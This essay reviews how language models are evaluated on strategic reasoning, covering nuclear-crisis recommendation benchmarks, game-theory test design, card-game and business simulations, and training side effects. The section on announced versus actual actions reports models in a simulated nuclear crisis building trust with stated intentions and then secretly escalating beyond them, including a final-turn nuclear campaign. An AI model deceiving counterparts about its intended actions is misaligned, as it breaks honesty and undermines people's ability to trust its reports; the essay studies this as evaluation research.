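The wrong answers now reflect different mistakes. South is the best response for a solver who puts the chance of a rival in North between 1/6 and 2/3, and West is the best response above 2/3, so someone who picks either may have responded correctly to a bad forecast. East is never the best response. When the chance of a rival in North is 1/6, North and South both earn about 2.67 on average, and at any other chance at least one of them earns more. A solver who picks East therefore isn't maximising average profit under any forecast, and better information about the rival's profits may not change their answer.

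A single answer could be a slip or a guess, so the evaluator needs several questions of this kind, with different numbers and with the mistakes assigned to different locations. Someone guessing at random on ten such questions has about a 1 in 2,400 chance of picking the row-averaging option eight or more times. A model that does so is almost certainly averaging the rows, even though its accuracy may be close to that of random guessing.

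## Strategic questions that have no correct answer

Without the sentence about the oven, the two-shop question has no correct answer, but a model still has to pick North or South, and its picks show which one it favours. Some researchers deliberately write questions like this, called tendency questions, to find out which option a model favours and how consistently.

Suppose an evaluator asks the version without the oven 100 times, listing North first in half of the runs, and the model picks South 70 times. The model leans towards South, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points. The evaluator then adds that the rival lives in South, and the model picks South in only 40 of another 100 runs. A drop of 30 points is too large to be luck, so the added sentence changed the model's choices. The evaluator can learn all this without knowing which location is better, but can't tell whether 70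 or 40 is closer to what a good shopkeeper would do. More runs would only measure the model's preference on this question more precisely. To find out whether the model avoids rivals in general, the evaluator needs many different questions.

Questions about war and diplomacy often have no correct answer because they leave out what the country wants. The shop question specifies that each shop cares only about its own profit. A crisis scenario rarely includes how much risk of nuclear war a government would accept to keep a province, so two experts who agree on every fact can still recommend different actions.

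### Nuclear recommendations from eight models

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues, has 151 scenarios with no answer key. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate a crisis. Another 25 each cover arms control (whether to cooperate with an agreement), non-proliferation (how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to pursue nuclear weapons). Two experts with doctorates in international relations wrote the scenarios, using situations from the scholarly literature and removing details that identified particular historical cases. Each expert reviewed the other's scenarios, and a third person checked them.

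The scenarios have blanks for countries and for added sentences. Filling these in produced 9,514 prompts, and eight models answered each one five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. Some scenarios produced many more prompts than others, so the researchers averaged the answers within each scenario before averaging across scenarios.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The last two columns below describe the five runs of each prompt.

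| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Five identical answers | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-4.7** | 32% | 45% | 22% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 38% | 42% | 20% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 45% | 39% | 15% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 36% | 48% | 15% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 58% | 29% | 11% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
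| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 46% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 40% | 50% | 9% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| **ERNIE 4.5** | 55% | 36% | 8% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |

The researchers call the sum of the two nuclear columns the nuclear-option rate. It ranges from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and almost all of it is threats.

These percentages depend on the list of options as well as the model. Two of the five options are nuclear, so random picks would be nuclear 40% of the time, and only one option avoids escalation. If the list had offered both "do nothing" and "open talks", the random rate would have been 33%, and the models might have chosen nuclear options less often too. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all saw the same options. GLM chose a nuclear option nearly three times as often as ERNIE.

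The rates also can't show which model reasons better. ERNIE might have a low rate because it weighs the dangers carefully, or because it avoids any option containing the word "nuclear". Without an answer key, nobody can say that 8% is too low or that 23% is too high.

On escalation, GLM looks like a hawk and Gemini like a dove, but those labels don't fit the other subjects. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control in 69% of answers, close to GLM's 72%. Claude had one of the lower nuclear-option rates but declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Among all 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, 10 on arms control, 5 on non-proliferation and none on proliferation.

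On proliferation, every model advised against acquiring nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. But every proliferation prompt also mentioned officials' opinions, typically a concern that building a weapon would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without testing prompts that omit these opinions, we can't tell how much they influenced the models' answers.

### How steady the answers are

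All five runs gave the same answer on 43% of the escalation prompts, 65% of those on arms control, 63% on non-proliferation and 99% on proliferation.

Five identical answers is a strict standard. A model that gave its most likely answer to each prompt 84.5% of the time would give five identical answers on only 43% of prompts. It would give at least four identical answers on about 83%, but the actual figure for escalation was 67%. So the models probably gave one answer consistently on some prompts and split their answers almost evenly on others.

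The kind of disagreement between a model's answers matters more than the amount to someone relying on its recommendation. On 24% of escalation prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in about a fifth of its answers, and 78% of those came from prompts where it chose a non-nuclear option in other runs. In most of the crises where it recommended a nuclear option, asking again could produce a milder answer.

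The researchers' main measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

The expected disagreement is the average disagreement between random pairs of answers drawn from all of a model's answers to different prompts. Alpha for escalation ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek to 0.78 for Gemini.

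For escalation, the researchers counted two answers as disagreeing only if they fell into different tiers: no escalation, conventional or nuclear. A model that recommended threatening nuclear weapons in four runs and using them in the fifth counts as perfectly consistent. With this grouping, the researchers did not have to decide whether a conventional attack is milder than a nuclear threat, but it hides a difference that most people would consider very important.

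Alpha is also a poor measure of consistency when nearly all answers are the same. On proliferation, DeepSeek's five runs agreed on almost every prompt, yet its alpha was about 0. It recommended acquiring nuclear weapons in fewer than one answer in a thousand, so random pairs of its answers would almost never disagree either. The formula therefore divides one tiny disagreement rate by another. The share of prompts with identical answers across runs is more informative here.

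Two things could make the runs differ. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to 1, so each model drew tokens in proportion to its own probabilities. They also reordered the options for every run. The results don't show how much of the disagreement each caused. An evaluator could find out by running each prompt several times with the order fixed and several times with it shuffled.

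Steadiness isn't a sign of good judgement. Gemini was the steadiest model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

### Changing the country or adding a sentence

How often the models recommended a nuclear option varied widely with the country receiving the advice. Averaged over the eight models, the rate was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan, 17% for Russia and France, 14% for the United Kingdom, 12% for China, 11% for India and Israel, and 10% for the United States. GLM recommended a nuclear option in 55% of its answers to North Korea. Claude was the only model whose rate wasn't highest for North Korea, at 14% compared with 16% for Pakistan.

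To test whether the differences between countries were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the country labels among otherwise identical prompts 10,000 times. For every model, the real differences were larger than chance could plausibly explain.

The sizes of the differences between countries are less certain than their existence, because some countries appeared in only a few scenarios and the averages therefore partly compare different questions. On arms control, the average refusal rate was 28% for Brazil and 81% for Israel. But every model's rate for Brazil is a multiple of 1/30, as it would be if Brazil had only six prompts, each run five times. All eight models refused on South Korea's behalf 100% of the time, so South Korea probably had very few prompts too.

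Adding sentences had a smaller effect. One version of each escalation prompt described the country's survival as at stake and mentioned a possible strategic nuclear strike. This raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate from 16% to 24%, and GPT's and GLM's rates by about four percentage points each. The changes for the other five models weren't statistically significant. When the prompt instead mentioned a tactical strike, which uses a smaller weapon, only DeepSeek's rate changed significantly, rising by about five points.

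A model sometimes has good reason to change its answer. Asking again or reordering the options adds no information about the crisis, so a good adviser's recommendation shouldn't depend on either. But a warning that the state may not survive does add information, and an adviser who ignored it might give worse advice. The country being advised is also relevant. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned that policy. A model that gave every country the same advice would have to ignore such differences.

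### Options the lists left out

A tendency can also come from the list of options, if the answer a model would have given isn't on it. One non-proliferation scenario describes an unstable regime that has bought nuclear materials. The stem mentions that some people favour diplomatic or economic measures, but the options are a military operation, covert sabotage and no action. DeepSeek answered "D", which wasn't an option, and explained that it preferred diplomatic and economic measures. The researchers recorded this as a failure to answer.

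The "None of the above" check mentioned earlier suggests how common such cases are. It covered 17 prompts, each from a different scenario. Models rejected all the listed options in 19% of responses on escalation and 39% on the other three subjects. Of the 40 alternatives they wrote, 19 combined several measures, 14 attached conditions to cooperation, 3 held escalation in reserve and only 4 proposed a single course of action.

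The two experts who wrote the scenarios then separately matched each alternative to the closest listed option, or answered that none was close, without knowing which model had written it. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one expert chose the option that the same model had usually picked in the main test, and for 20 of those both did. Of the 12 that neither expert matched this way, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Jensen and colleagues conclude that most alternatives amount to a listed option with caveats, which supports their lists.

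I find this fairly convincing on escalation. Only one of the 40 alternatives contained any nuclear element, so there is no sign that the lists hid a preference for making more nuclear threats. However, the experts were judging how well their own options covered the alternatives, so they might have been generous.

On arms control, all 14 alternatives made cooperation conditional, so the conditions are an essential part of the answer. When the only options are to cooperate or not, a model that would cooperate only on certain conditions has to drop them or refuse. GLM's refusal rate of 72% could therefore reflect opposition to arms control or support for it on better terms. Matching an answer like "yes, if the other side accepts inspections" to the nearest option doesn't distinguish the two, because the match depends on how demanding the person doing it considers the conditions.

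The check covered only three arms control scenarios, with one run per model, so 14 out of 24 is a rough estimate. Offering "None of the above" may encourage models to choose it, as happened on some tests that do have correct answers. Free-text answers to the same prompts would show how many models raise conditions without being offered that option.

### When a difference is called a bias

The same team had built a broader test a year earlier. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The team filled in different countries to make 66,473 questions, which it put to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

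Some of the escalation scenarios offered only force or no force, while others also offered a threat of force. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time when it had two options, but mostly recommended the threat when it had three. An evaluator who saw only the two-option results would have called Gemini one of the more warlike models.

The 2025 test is also a weaker measure of consistency. The open models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. A model that gave force a 51% probability and the alternative 49% would recommend force every time, so a slight preference would look like a firm one. The closed models answered five times each, so the two groups weren't measured in quite the same way.

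The larger change between the two studies is in how the researchers describe differences between countries. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues reported that models often recommended less force to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom, and called this a bias. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, by three of these researchers, all at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributed the pattern to the models' training data, which the study hadn't examined. It also described the models' preference for cooperation as a bias towards diplomacy.

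By 2026, the team had become more careful. The nuclear study states that a difference between countries is a bias only relative to a neutral reference point, which the study doesn't have. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), from Scale AI, which built both tests with the think tank, likewise says that the data can't distinguish biases from legitimate differences between scenarios. I think the later position is right. The results also give reason to doubt the earlier one. In 2025, the United States was among the countries most likely to be told to use force, while in 2026 it was the least likely to be told to threaten or use nuclear weapons. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and weapons were different, but neither shows a general attitude towards the United States.

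An evaluator who wants to call an answer wrong has to state what it should have been. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, do this for attitudes to risk. Whether to take a sure $40 or a coin flip for $100 is a matter of taste. The researchers wanted a model with a particular degree of caution, so they specified how much it should value an amount of money $x$:

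$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

An agent with these preferences values the coin flip at about $38, so it should take a sure $40 over the flip but choose the flip over a sure $5. The tendency question now has a correct answer, though only for agents that are supposed to have those preferences. A government could do the same for foreign policy by writing down its doctrine and counting how often a model's advice departs from it.

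### Attitudes before and after training

Tendency questions can also show whether training has changed a model, since an evaluator can ask them before and after. The 130 attitude questions in DTBench are useful for this because each answer can agree with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it causes, so in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already inside them.

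In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained the model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. Evidential reasoning can favour cooperation here, because a player's choice is evidence of what its copy will do. But the training compared each attempt with others from the same batch, where betrayal always scored higher than cooperation, so Kimi learned to betray its copy.

Its answers to the attitude questions moved in the same direction. On 24 questions, it switched from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and on 2 it switched the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 100,000 tries. The training problems never mentioned decision theory, so the training affected more than the task itself.

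Counting switched answers can still mislead if each question is asked only once before training and once after. In one question, the model is told that users of an internet forum strongly preferred taking one box in a survey, and it has to say which theory it agrees with more. When the researchers asked this question about 1,000 times, Kimi chose causal theory in 12% of runs before training and 25% after. It had become about twice as likely to choose causal theory, but its usual answer was the same, so a single run before and after would probably have shown no change.

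Dhoot and colleagues used the DTBench questions to check whether training models to be cautious had side effects. Across all their checks, the only side effect they found consistently in all four models was a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which appeared on a different set of questions. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a model to exploit a cooperative opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model then became more selfish on other tasks, including one in which a player decides how much money to share with someone who has no say.

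These comparisons don't require an answer key, because they compare a model's answers with its own earlier ones. They can show that training moved a model towards causal decision theory, but not whether that was an improvement.

### Choosing an option and acting on it

A stable preference among listed options may still not carry over to a task without them. Dhoot and colleagues compared their own method, which trains a model on a written description of a cautious character, with three methods that train it on multiple-choice questions about gambles. They then changed the format, for example by embedding the decision in a longer piece of work or requiring the model to act through a software tool. On average across four such changes, the two Qwen models took the suitably cautious action only 46% to 57% of the time when trained on multiple-choice questions. The best versions trained on a character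 description did so 90% and 95% of the time. The two Gemma models showed no such advantage, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

Removing the options and letting the model divide a budget freely was the most revealing change. Models trained on the multiple-choice questions often replied in the style of their training answers and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had learned to pick the cautious option from a list, so a test that used only lists would have made them look cautious.

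The nuclear prompts also cast the model as an adviser and give it no goal beyond recommending an action. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a few simulated crises in which AI players avoided war until one side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. The game then turned nuclear. An agent in use would normally have an objective, so how often it chooses the nuclear option as an adviser without one could be a poor guide to what it would do.

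## Choosing an answer compared with playing a game

A model can also fail to apply an idea it has just explained correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, psychology and game theory, including best response and mixed-strategy equilibrium. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that could define a concept could also recognise an example of it, write a new one, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

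Even after giving a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 27% of the yes-or-no recognition questions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures cover all three subjects, not game theory alone. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which failed 52% of the editing tasks.

Stanford AIMS Lab's web page *Potemkin Understanding* shows sample answers to one of the editing tasks. John and Alexa are going on a first date, and each can dress up or down. If both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. The model has to make the game symmetric, so that swapping the players would change nothing. DeepSeek-V3's table still gave John 2 and Alexa −3. Gemini 2.0 Flash described a version in which both get 2, which does make the game symmetric, but the grader marked that wrong too. Some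 of the measured gap may therefore come from the grading.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a subject in only a few ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand the subject in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are weaker evidence that a model understands it. In the two-shop question, a solver who averages the rows will choose the distractor, but a model could avoid that mistake and still not understand what a best response is.

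### Good forecasts and poor moves

These tasks all require written answers, so they don't show what a model does during a game. Early experiments in which models played games found a similar gap between predicting an opponent and responding to it. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 could predict the next move of a partner who alternated between two options, but it began to alternate too, from the sixth round, only when prompted to think through the partner's move before choosing its own. In *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023), models playing rock-paper-scissors picked up some of an opponent's repeating pattern but didn't choose the moves that would beat it.

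Sobotka and colleagues measured the gap more closely with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model played repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent with fixed habits. The researchers showed it the payoffs and every earlier round. They also asked it to state, from the same information, how likely the opponent was to choose each action.

All three models would have earned more by giving the best response to their own stated forecast. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random play and ideal play. The researchers also report that a best response to the forecast they decoded from a model's internal numbers would have raised its payoff in about 95% of games. That figure is less informative than the 34.4% because it overstates the problem. They compared the best response with the probabilities the model gave to both letters, so even a small probability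 on the worse letter counts as a loss.

Part of the failure came from the answer format. The models had to reply with a single letter, and they favoured A. When A was the best response, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but they were much less reliable when the best response was B. After the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favoured A, even though it now stood for the other action.

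The gap is smaller in at least one newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. The gap mostly closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### What one answer leaves out

Suppose the two shops are market stalls that can move every week, with the same profits as before. You can now do more than pick a location, but you have to think of the other options yourself. You might pay the rival to move, or find out where the rival has booked before you choose. If the rival has a 25% chance of being in North, South is your better choice and earns 3 on average. If you could first find out where the rival had booked, you would earn 6 a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3.75, so it would be worth paying up to 0.75 to find out. A test writer who listed either of these options would give away the idea.

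You can also learn from the rival's behaviour. If it has opened in North in four of the last ten weeks, it evidently doesn't always follow its dominant strategy. South is now your best response, unless you have reason to think the rival has changed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against 240 standard strategies. They did at least as well as the best of those strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. When the opponent's strategy changed midway, the models detected the change within a few rounds but adapted more slowly than people did.

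Repeated play also makes trust possible. In the version where you earn 8 in South when the rival is in North, paying the rival 4 to go to North leaves each of you 1 better off. Suppose you promise to pay at the end of each week it spends there, with no contract to enforce the promise. If you break it, you gain 4 that week but lose 1 in every later week, because the rival stops cooperating. You therefore make more money by keeping your word only if you expect more than four further weeks of business. In the last week, you have no financial reason to pay. In a single question, you can say whether you would keep the promise, but your answer doesn't affect whether the rival trusts you next time.

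### Matching pennies

Some strategic problems require a player to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, you and a rival each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. You win 1 from the rival if the coins match and lose 1 if they don't. If the rival shows heads with probability $q$, your average winnings are

$$\text{heads: } 2q - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{tails: } 1 - 2q$$

Heads is better when $q$ is above 1/2 and tails when it is below. You can exploit a rival who favors either side, and the rival can exploit you if you do the same. In the only Nash equilibrium, you both play a mixed strategy, showing heads at random half the time. Heads and tails then both earn 0 on average, so a test writer can't mark either one as correct. The question "With what probability should you show heads?" has a correct answer, 1/2, but a solver can give it without being able to play that way.

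Asking many times doesn't solve the problem. If the evaluator shuffles the options, a model that always picks the first one will choose heads in about half of the runs, because the shuffling program does the randomising. On Jensen and colleagues' arms control questions, Llama picked the second option 65% of the time. If it did that in matching pennies with the options in a fixed order, a rival who noticed would win 65% of the rounds and gain 0.30 per round on average. Shuffling the options would make the same habit look like equilibrium play.

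A fixed order isn't enough either, because separate runs have no history. A player who alternates heads and tails has a half-and-half split but loses every round to anyone who spots the pattern. This player changes sides 99 times in 100 rounds, while a fair coin changes about 50 times. The evaluator needs to look at the sequence, or have the model play against a program that predicts its next move from its earlier ones.

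The choice of opponent matters here. Against a rival who randomises evenly, every way of playing earns 0 on average, so winnings alone can't identify a good player. Ferraz and colleagues therefore couldn't use payoffs to rank players in the matching-pennies games among their 144 games, because equilibrium play and random play earn the same in them. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which used rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, found that models rely on the same kinds of shortcuts as people but apply them more rigidly. An opponent could exploit that rigidity, but a score against a random player wouldn't reveal it.

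### Fifty new card games

Models may have learned the solutions to famous games. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with a program that generates new betting games with hidden cards. They generated 12,351 games, kept 2,000 that passed checks for playability and fairness, and selected 50 that differed widely. In one, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. This game tests whether a model seeks information when it may have to pay for it.

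Twelve models played 40,412 matches. They played deals in pairs, swapping seats for the second deal to reduce the effect of luck with the cards. On every turn, the model received a list of legal actions, so each move was itself a multiple-choice question. The game added hidden information and consequences that depended on later moves.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.63 to 0.72 chips per game above the average of all twelve models. Llama 3.3 70B scored 2.56 chips per game below the average. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as large on the eight hardest games.

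The researchers could calculate an equilibrium exactly for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against an opponent that played the equilibrium, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as the best available move.

Yet the models rarely randomised as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always made the same choice in the same position. A model can do this and still break even, because several actions can earn the same amount against an equilibrium opponent, as in matching pennies. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent exploiting this predictability would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. They assume that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited all of its predictable choices at once might gain more.

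The researchers also tested how knowing an opponent's strategy affects a model's play. Some opponents were programs with fixed strategies, which the researchers either described to the model in full or kept hidden. In the five games where they could calculate the best response, they scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
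| **GPT-5.4** | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are within sampling error. The two newer models made almost perfect use of a strategy once they knew it, so in these games they showed almost none of the gap between knowing and acting that Sobotka and colleagues found. Llama 3.3 70B did no better with the description than without it. The hidden condition provides little evidence about learning, because each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches.

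Models that did well in these games also tended to do well in others. The researchers built six more games, including a market and a negotiation, and the ranking of ten models on them correlated at 0.95 with the original ranking. LM Arena, a leaderboard of chat quality, predicted the results less well.

### Eight years at a battery company

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested longer plans with Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation in which the player runs a battery company for eight years. At first, an established product brings in about 80% of revenue and an emerging one the rest. Research on the emerging product takes years to pay off, while sales of the established one start to fall around the fourth year. Each year, the model receives the company's data and replies with 14 numbers, which set sales forecasts, prices and research budgets. The researchers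 changed all the names so that models wouldn't recognise the exercise and recall published advice.

The score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the emerging product. Allen and McDonald tested 21 proprietary and 13 open models and compared them with past results from 249 MBA students. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the students' average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below it.

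Among models up to o4-mini, higher scores on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, tended to go with better results in the simulation. Among the latest models, the correlation was negative. The relationship with LM Arena ratings also levelled off or reversed. If this pattern holds, a model's multiple-choice scores can rise while its long-term planning gets worse. However, the researchers used the same models to identify the turning point and to describe the trends on either side of it, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

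The scoring method may explain more of the low scores. The prompt didn't say whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth. GPT-5 made high profits and stopped research on the emerging product. That is a reasonable plan if the main goal is profit over those eight years, but two thirds of the score depends on revenue. When a revised prompt stressed the emerging product, GPT-5 improved slightly and o3-mini did much worse. The low scores partly reflect how the models interpreted incomplete instructions, as with an ambiguous test question. But even with the revised prompt, GPT-5 scored below the best smaller models with the original one.

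The simulation tests planning more than strategic reasoning, because competition appears as news and falling prices, and no rival responds to the player's moves. It also doesn't test information-seeking, since the model receives all the data automatically. The newest models Allen and McDonald tested date from late 2025. Newer models' strong results in GENSTRAT don't show that the weakness is gone, because those games last minutes and state the goal clearly.

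### Announcing one action and taking another

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and forecast the other's move. They then announced an intended action and privately chose a real one from a list of 30. The real action could differ from the announced one.

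Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at higher levels of escalation it usually went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude built up trust and then exploited it. A single answer could not show this pattern, because it depends on earlier moves that a rival has seen.

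In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back against Gemini for 18 turns and sometimes did much less than it had announced. Gemini noted this pattern and predicted a conventional attack. On the final turn, GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The simulation, which sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, changed this choice to all-out nuclear war.

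Payne describes GPT-5.2 as using its reputation as a weapon, but its moves would look the same if it had been genuinely restrained until the deadline removed its reason for restraint. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games and two of six with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

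GPT-5.2 took Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice test and also played Payne's simulation, so its results can be roughly compared. On the test, it recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 0.01% of its answers on escalation. In the simulation, it reached at least tactical nuclear use in 64% of its games. A game counts even if this happened on only one of many turns, and accidents may have caused some cases. GPT-5.2 was also trying to win in the simulation but only giving advice on the test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of playing. It still adds to the doubt that a model's answers as an adviser predict what it would do in charge.

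### Finding the mistake behind a lost game

A win or a loss also needs interpreting. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) had 17 models play eight games, with 20 matches between each pair in each game. Before every move, a model answered two or three questions about the position, and a program checked the answers. Game results were scored from −1 to 1, and the answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the scores for Texas hold'em poker.

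| | Result | Intermediate answers |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| **Gemini Pro** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | −0.19 | 0.68 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | −0.23 | 0.47 |

Gemini Pro had the third-best poker results of the 17 models, although it got most of the questions wrong. It may have been lucky, or its style may have suited these opponents. Llama 3.1 70B lost heavily because it sometimes mistook a modest hand, such as two pair, for a full house and then bet all its chips. It first needs to read its cards correctly, but a poker player who saw only the result might advise it to bet less.

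In the video game Pong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best intermediate score, 0.97, but a result of only 0.12. It predicted the ball's position correctly but kept trying to centre its paddle there, although the prompt told it to use the paddle's corner. Because the game skipped frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth while the ball went past. The model lost because it ignored an instruction specific to this software, so the low result is weak evidence about its strategic reasoning.

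Game results can also reflect a model's ability to follow rules as well as its strategy. Five of the models rarely made a legal move in checkers, and Lin and colleagues gave them −0.5 when calculating averages. A program that picked legal moves at random scored −0.01. Results also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o with the intermediate questions and strategic advice won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe against GPT-4o without them. All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these cases are more useful for showing how results mislead than for judging current models.

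Small samples of matches are noisy, and playing enough matches to reduce the noise is expensive. If two equal players meet 20 times and never draw, they will finish 13–7 or further apart about one time in four. Claude's eight wins in 12 games in Payne's simulation are consistent with a true win rate from about 35% to 90%. Even more than 40,000 matches didn't settle the order of GENSTRAT's top four models. GENSTRAT also needed corrections to a bug in its game engine and errors in its rulebooks, though these moved no model by more than one place.

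A game also tests a model only in the situations that happen to arise. A model that usually wins early may rarely have to defend a bad position. Evaluators can save positions from real games and give the same ones to every model, including models that would never have reached them. GENSTRAT checked each decision in its solved games and found that the weakest models chose a move as good as any available 89% of the time on the easiest third of those games and 69% on the hardest third. The hardest games in the full set are too large to solve, so evaluators can rank models on them only through matches.

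For a position from the market-stall game, an evaluator could show the last ten weeks and ask four questions:

> 1. In how many of these weeks did the rival open in North?
>
> 2. How likely is it to open there next week?
>
> 3. If that chance is 40%, which location earns you more on average?
>
> 4. Where will you open next week?

Suppose the rival was in North in four of the ten weeks, and a model opened in North and did badly. If it answers "two" to the first question, it misread the record. If it counts correctly but forecasts 10%, the error is in the forecast, because North is the best response to that forecast. If it forecasts 40% and answers South to the third question but still opens in North, it isn't using those answers when it plays.

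The evaluator should ask these questions in separate conversations because the third could prompt the right answer to the fourth. If the model gets all four right but still opens in North when it plays, it can solve the position when someone points it out but doesn't solve it unprompted during a game.
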